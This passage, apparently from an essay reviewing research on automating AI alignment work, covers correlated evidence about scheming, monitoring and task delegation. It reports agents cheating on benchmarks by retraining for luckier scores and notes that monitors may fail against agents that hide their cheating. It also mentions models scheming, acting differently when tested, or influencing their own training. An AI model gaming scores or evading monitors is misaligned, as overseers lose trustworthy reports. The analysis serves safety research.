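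Bowkis and colleagues describe how a careful research program could fail, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Still, at least one company's risk report has already had similar weaknesses. In May 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

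Anthropic's next report did better. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can therefore catch some overconfidence, at least while people can follow the arguments and the company shares its evidence.

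### Ten papers that share an assumption

People can reach a wrong overall assessment even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the successor isn't scheming. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the overall assessment depends on whether the papers are independent.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper favors safety by 2 to 1. More exactly, each experiment is certain to give a reassuring result if the successor is safe, and has a 50% chance of giving one if the successor is scheming. If the experiments are independent, a scheming successor would pass all ten only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favor of safety:

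risk = 1 ÷ (1,024 + 1) = 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten experiments rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that the theory has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the experiments show nothing, because they would give reassuring results whether or not the successor was scheming. The chance that a scheming successor passes all ten is now

0.8 × (1 ÷ 1,024) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2008

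A safe successor still passes for certain, so

risk = 0.2008 ÷ (1 + 0.2008) = 17%

The risk is about 170 times as high as it seemed, although every paper contains the same results as before. More papers of the same kind would hardly help:

| Reassuring papers | Risk if independent | Risk if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

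The risk can't fall below 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 16.7%, however many papers the agents write. Testing the theory itself is much more useful than writing more papers. If researchers could reduce its chance of being false from 20% to 2%, the risk would fall to about 2%. Using unrelated theories also helps. If five papers relied on one theory and five on another, each with a 20% chance of being false, the risk would be about 5%.

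Automated research could make shared assumptions more common. Copies of the same model have the same parameters and training data, and agents trained with the same reward model pick up the same biases. Human researchers also share methods and blind spots, though to a lesser degree. Agents can also write far more papers than people, which makes the connections between papers harder to trace.

Papers that seemed independent can also become unreliable together and without warning. For example, if a new agent learned to influence its own training, that would undermine every paper that had assumed agents couldn't.

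Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents produce a small set of new, highly informative results, which people could check much more carefully than the whole body of research. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the whole body from this set, and the set's score would depend on how well that agent did. If an agent selected a few key papers for people to combine instead, people would have to trust its selection. However, if the whole body of research shared an error, a set that helped the second agent predict the mistaken conclusions would still score well.

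Debate and decomposition don't yet solve the problem either. Most versions assume that once people have judged the parts of a question, the answers are easy to combine. In a safety assessment they are hard to combine, because the answers are probabilities that depend on one another.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Researchers who work on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, also have to make difficult judgments. Griffin's note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, argues that they have an important advantage because they can usually test the result without much danger.

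A developer who wants an AI system to make money could reward it for gains in a simulated trading account, then in a real account, and finally for raising the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct than the last, and failing it costs more, but the developer can recover from a loss and try again. Similarly, the developer may not be able to tell at first whether an idea for improving a model is good, but will eventually find out from the model's benchmark scores.

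Alignment researchers can test their work safely but indirectly, for example by asking experts whether it looks good. The direct test is to release a very capable system, but that may cause a catastrophe, after which nobody can correct the mistake and try again.

How serious this is depends partly on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. Griffin notes that people disagree about whether experiments on current models reveal much about systems more capable than humans, and about whether capabilities will grow smoothly or in jumps. One reader replied that progress has been fast but very continuous, and that the gaps between models have become smaller as companies release them more often.

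Automating safety research would be safer if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last, because problems in one model could give a warning about the next. But a model might behave well only while it is too weak to get away with misbehaving, and then its good record would be misleading. Frequent releases also leave less time to study each model, so smaller increases in capability don't help much if the company makes them more quickly.

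### What agents can already fix

Chen and colleagues chose their task, reducing known alignment failures, partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Methods are scored on a benchmark, so an agent can't succeed merely by persuading a reviewer. The agents outperformed human researchers, who were at a disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents could. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

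The same work includes an early trial of one generation of AI helping to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

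This supports the hope that agents can help align their successors if each step is small. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the scores measure its behavior in simulated conversations run by an AI auditor. Someone still has to judge what the scores imply about its behavior after release.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 attempts became a method that the researchers reported. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitoring might work less well against agents that were.

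Chen and colleagues see two further limits. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each possible fix would take much longer. They warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

These results are good evidence that agents can contribute to alignment research. They don't resolve the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues, who expect agents to become good at measurable tasks but doubt the judgments needed to turn measurements into a safety assessment.

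### Using experiments to improve oversight

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He proposes first automating the research that experiments can check, then using that research to make AI systems more trustworthy at conceptual work.

The plan relies on two ways of evaluating research, which Carlsmith calls output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it carefully (output-focused) or find out who wrote it and how experts reviewed it (process-focused). If people can't judge an AI system's research directly, they need to know more about how the system works and how it behaves in other situations.

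Automated researchers could help with both kinds of evaluation. They could run many experiments on debate, decomposition and other methods that help people judge difficult work. They could also study how training on checkable tasks affects behavior on other tasks, and use interpretability research to look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings.

Carlsmith also expects help from ordinary commercial incentives. Companies want AI systems to do research in fields such as biology, where results are also hard to judge, so they have good reason to develop better evaluation methods. But he notes that mistakes in other fields may be less dangerous, and that these methods may arrive after AI has begun to improve itself very quickly.

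His plan sensibly begins where feedback is best, but researchers still have to make a difficult judgment. They can usually test an oversight method only on questions whose answers somebody knows, and they must then decide whether it will also work on questions that nobody can answer. If they decide wrongly, all later research that relied on the method could contain the same error, like the ten papers that share a false theory.

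Even so, people can examine one method of oversight much more thoroughly than they can thousands of separate papers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that automating alignment research at the level of the best human experts won't first require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. He accepts that a safety assessment will always be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

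### Training for truth-seeking

Another proposal is to reward good habits of inquiry instead of correct conclusions, to avoid the limits of human knowledge. In the 2025 post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer responds to the worry that an AI trained by confused people will repeat their confusions. He suggests giving agents research questions and grading how well they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.

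Graders may reward agents for agreeing with them, so Clymer would ask, for example, how student loan policies affect university enrollment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents under different conditions and have them debate important decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model. They could test the approach by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking whether the agents make accurate forecasts or rediscover later scientific results.

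Clymer expects the habits to carry over from questions people can grade to questions they can't, provided the agents start out making an honest effort and keep making it as the work gets harder. The agents might help sustain that effort by monitoring one another and reporting any agent whose behavior has begun to change.

Evidence on transfer offers mixed support for this proposal. OpenAI found that training a model for good conduct improved its behavior in many other settings, which suggests that honest effort may carry over fairly well. Skill seems to carry over much less from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, so an agent could sincerely report its uncertainties and still miss the most important one.

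Graders can see whether a report discusses its uncertainties, but they may not know which ones it left out. One reader of Clymer's post objected that the real danger is work with faults so subtle that people can hardly tell it from good work. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle faults should find them, to the extent that people can identify such faults. That limits the training to faults that graders can identify, unless the agents learn something more general.

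The test on withheld research would be valuable because the correct answers are already known. If agents trained this way made many discoveries that people made only later, their judgment would deserve more trust. But the discoveries most useful for the test are ones that experiments have confirmed, so the results would be weaker evidence of the agents' judgment on open conceptual questions.

### Training conceptual reasoning deliberately

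Developers could also treat good judgment without feedback as a separate skill and train it directly. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that AI systems would need to reason well where feedback is poor or absent, and do good work on confusing conceptual problems, before people could let them manage AI development almost entirely. General improvements in capabilities probably wouldn't supply enough of this skill, so developers would have to work on it deliberately.

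The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives developers a target, and the steady rise in scores suggests that the skill can improve. Experts' ratings of arguments could also be used as a training reward. But one researcher produced most of the index's ratings, and AI judges can be too lenient toward bad objections. A model trained heavily on such ratings might learn the raters' preferences instead of better judgment.

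Redwood Research hopes that the first systems, even if imperfect, would be good enough to improve the alignment and judgment of their successors, which would then do the same for later ones. Given a good start, it puts the chance of managing the risks successfully at perhaps more than 90%, with only about a month's lead over rival developers and other outside threats. Redwood is fairly confident that such self-correction is possible, but unsure how hard it would be to reach the necessary starting point.

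That 90% estimate leaves out much of the difficulty. The post largely assumes that other work has already dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently when they know people are testing them. Developers would also have to recognize that they had achieved a good start, and Bowkis and colleagues think people may get this kind of judgment wrong.

### Human researchers lack clean feedback too

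All these worries about AI judgment also apply to people. Human alignment researchers can't release a dangerous system to test their theories. They often disagree about which research proposals are good, and the evidence on philosophers gives little reason to think that years of practice without clear feedback make judgment reliable. A fair comparison would therefore measure AI systems against fallible people rather than an ideal judge.

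Clymer argues that if agents make the same kind of honest effort as the people they replace, the situation is no worse than if people did the research. Carlsmith points out that anyone who expects people to solve alignment without AI seems to assume that people can recognize a solution.

Given this objection, models' lack of clean feedback is not enough reason to keep the work with people. There must also be a relevant difference between people and models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, but they expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Reviewers know the mistakes people usually make and may overlook stranger ones. Agents may also produce arguments that people can't follow, or so many papers that reviewers have to rush.

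Carlsmith adds that people usually have evidence about a colleague's intentions. They can often assume the colleague is trying to do good research and not just to get a good evaluation. They may have much less reason to assume this about an AI system, so they have to examine its work more carefully.

AI agents could make fewer serious errors than human researchers and still leave more undetected, if their errors are harder to find. Suppose 10 of every 100 human papers contain a serious error and reviewers catch eight, which leaves two. If only six of every 100 AI papers contain a serious error but reviewers catch half of them, three remain. If the agents also write ten times as many papers, 30 remain, compared with two from the human researchers.

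These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for difficult alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with help from other agents. The results would show which errors escape review and which review methods work best. Even a rough figure would be useful, though deliberately hidden errors may differ from accidental ones.

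Comparing agents with people may show that agents should do a piece of research because they would do it at least as well, but it can't show that a system is safe to release. If neither people nor agents can reliably judge how dangerous the system is, the company has a reason to wait, regardless of who did the research.

### Which tasks to delegate

Letting AI systems help with research requires much less trust than letting them take it over. One reader of Clymer's post suggested that systems able to complete week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas, might make safety work five to ten times faster. Another doubted this, because a deep understanding of intelligence may depend on much more than such tasks. Even the first reader distinguished such help from handing over the decisions.

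Redwood Research similarly describes trusting AI systems fully on some tasks while people supervise them on others. The evidence suggests dividing the work according to how soon someone would notice an error and how much harm it could do before then:

| Decision | Tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | Writing and running code for experiments; reducing failures that several benchmarks measure; searching for prompts that cause bad behavior | Tests expose many errors quickly, and a failed attempt usually does little harm |
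| Delegate with human review | Proposing projects; designing benchmarks; interpreting results; ranking objections to a safety argument | Agents are useful, but their mistakes can look convincing, and later research may rely on them |
| Keep with people | Judging what tests reveal about a more capable system; combining evidence into a safety assessment; deciding whether to release | No safe test is sure to expose an error in time |

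Agents assigned to reduce measurable failures still need supervision, including tests they haven't seen and monitors that look for cheating. They also need several different measures to work on, because Chen and colleagues found that improving the score on only one benchmark didn't produce a fix that worked more generally.

Reviewers can't check everything in the middle group equally closely. A new benchmark deserves more attention than a single experiment, because a flaw in the benchmark affects every method that agents develop with it, while a flaw in the experiment may affect only one paper. For the same reason, reviewers should look for assumptions that many papers share. Models agree only weakly with researchers on safety proposals, which is a reason to review the models' choice of projects, though researchers also disagree with one another.

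Agents can still help with the tasks that people keep. An agent could list objections to a safety assessment, search for hidden connections between papers, or estimate the risk independently. Its objections are more useful than its approval, because people can often check a problem it finds, but when it reports none, they can't tell whether the assessment is sound or the agent missed something.

People should keep the final judgment partly because their mistakes are likely to differ from the agents'. This is a weaker reason than saying that people judge well, and it assumes that they examine the evidence, because a committee that signs whatever the agents recommend adds no protection.

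Tasks could move between the groups as evidence improves. Developers could test agents by having them continue real research projects whose outcomes the agents haven't seen, or by checking whether they can combine forecasts of events that depend on one another. Good results would justify delegating more, although neither test involves a system more capable than its judges.

### Why relative speed matters

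How long people can keep making these judgments themselves depends on how quickly AI capabilities advance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

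The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Lorica, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate.

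Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress could be slower on tasks without them. That would be a problem for safety research, because capabilities could improve faster than the judgment needed to assess safety.

Suppose developing the next generation of a model and preparing its safety assessment each used to take 12 months, with the assessment split evenly between measurable work and human judgment. If development becomes twice as fast and agents also double the speed of the measurable work, the model is ready in six months, but the assessment takes nine (three of measurable work and six of judgment) and is three months late.

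Even if agents did the measurable work instantly, people would need all six months for the rest. If development became three times as fast, the model would be ready in four months, and no amount of help with measurable tasks would be enough. It would be much less dangerous if capability and safety research both became twice as fast, though people would still have less time to notice unexpected problems.

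Redwood Research describes this extra burden as a tax, meaning the effort needed to keep AI systems aligned and wise relative to the effort needed to make them more capable. The tax could be negligible if researchers find solutions that keep working as capabilities grow, or safety could require ten times as much effort as capabilities. Nobody knows which is closer, so a company can't assume that assigning a fixed share of its automated researchers to safety will be enough.

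Carlsmith therefore considers it extremely important to be able to slow capabilities progress, even if automating safety research goes well. In the example with doubled speed, a delay of three months would give people time to finish the assessment. Letting agents make the remaining judgments could also meet the deadline, but researchers would first need a way to check whether agents make them well.
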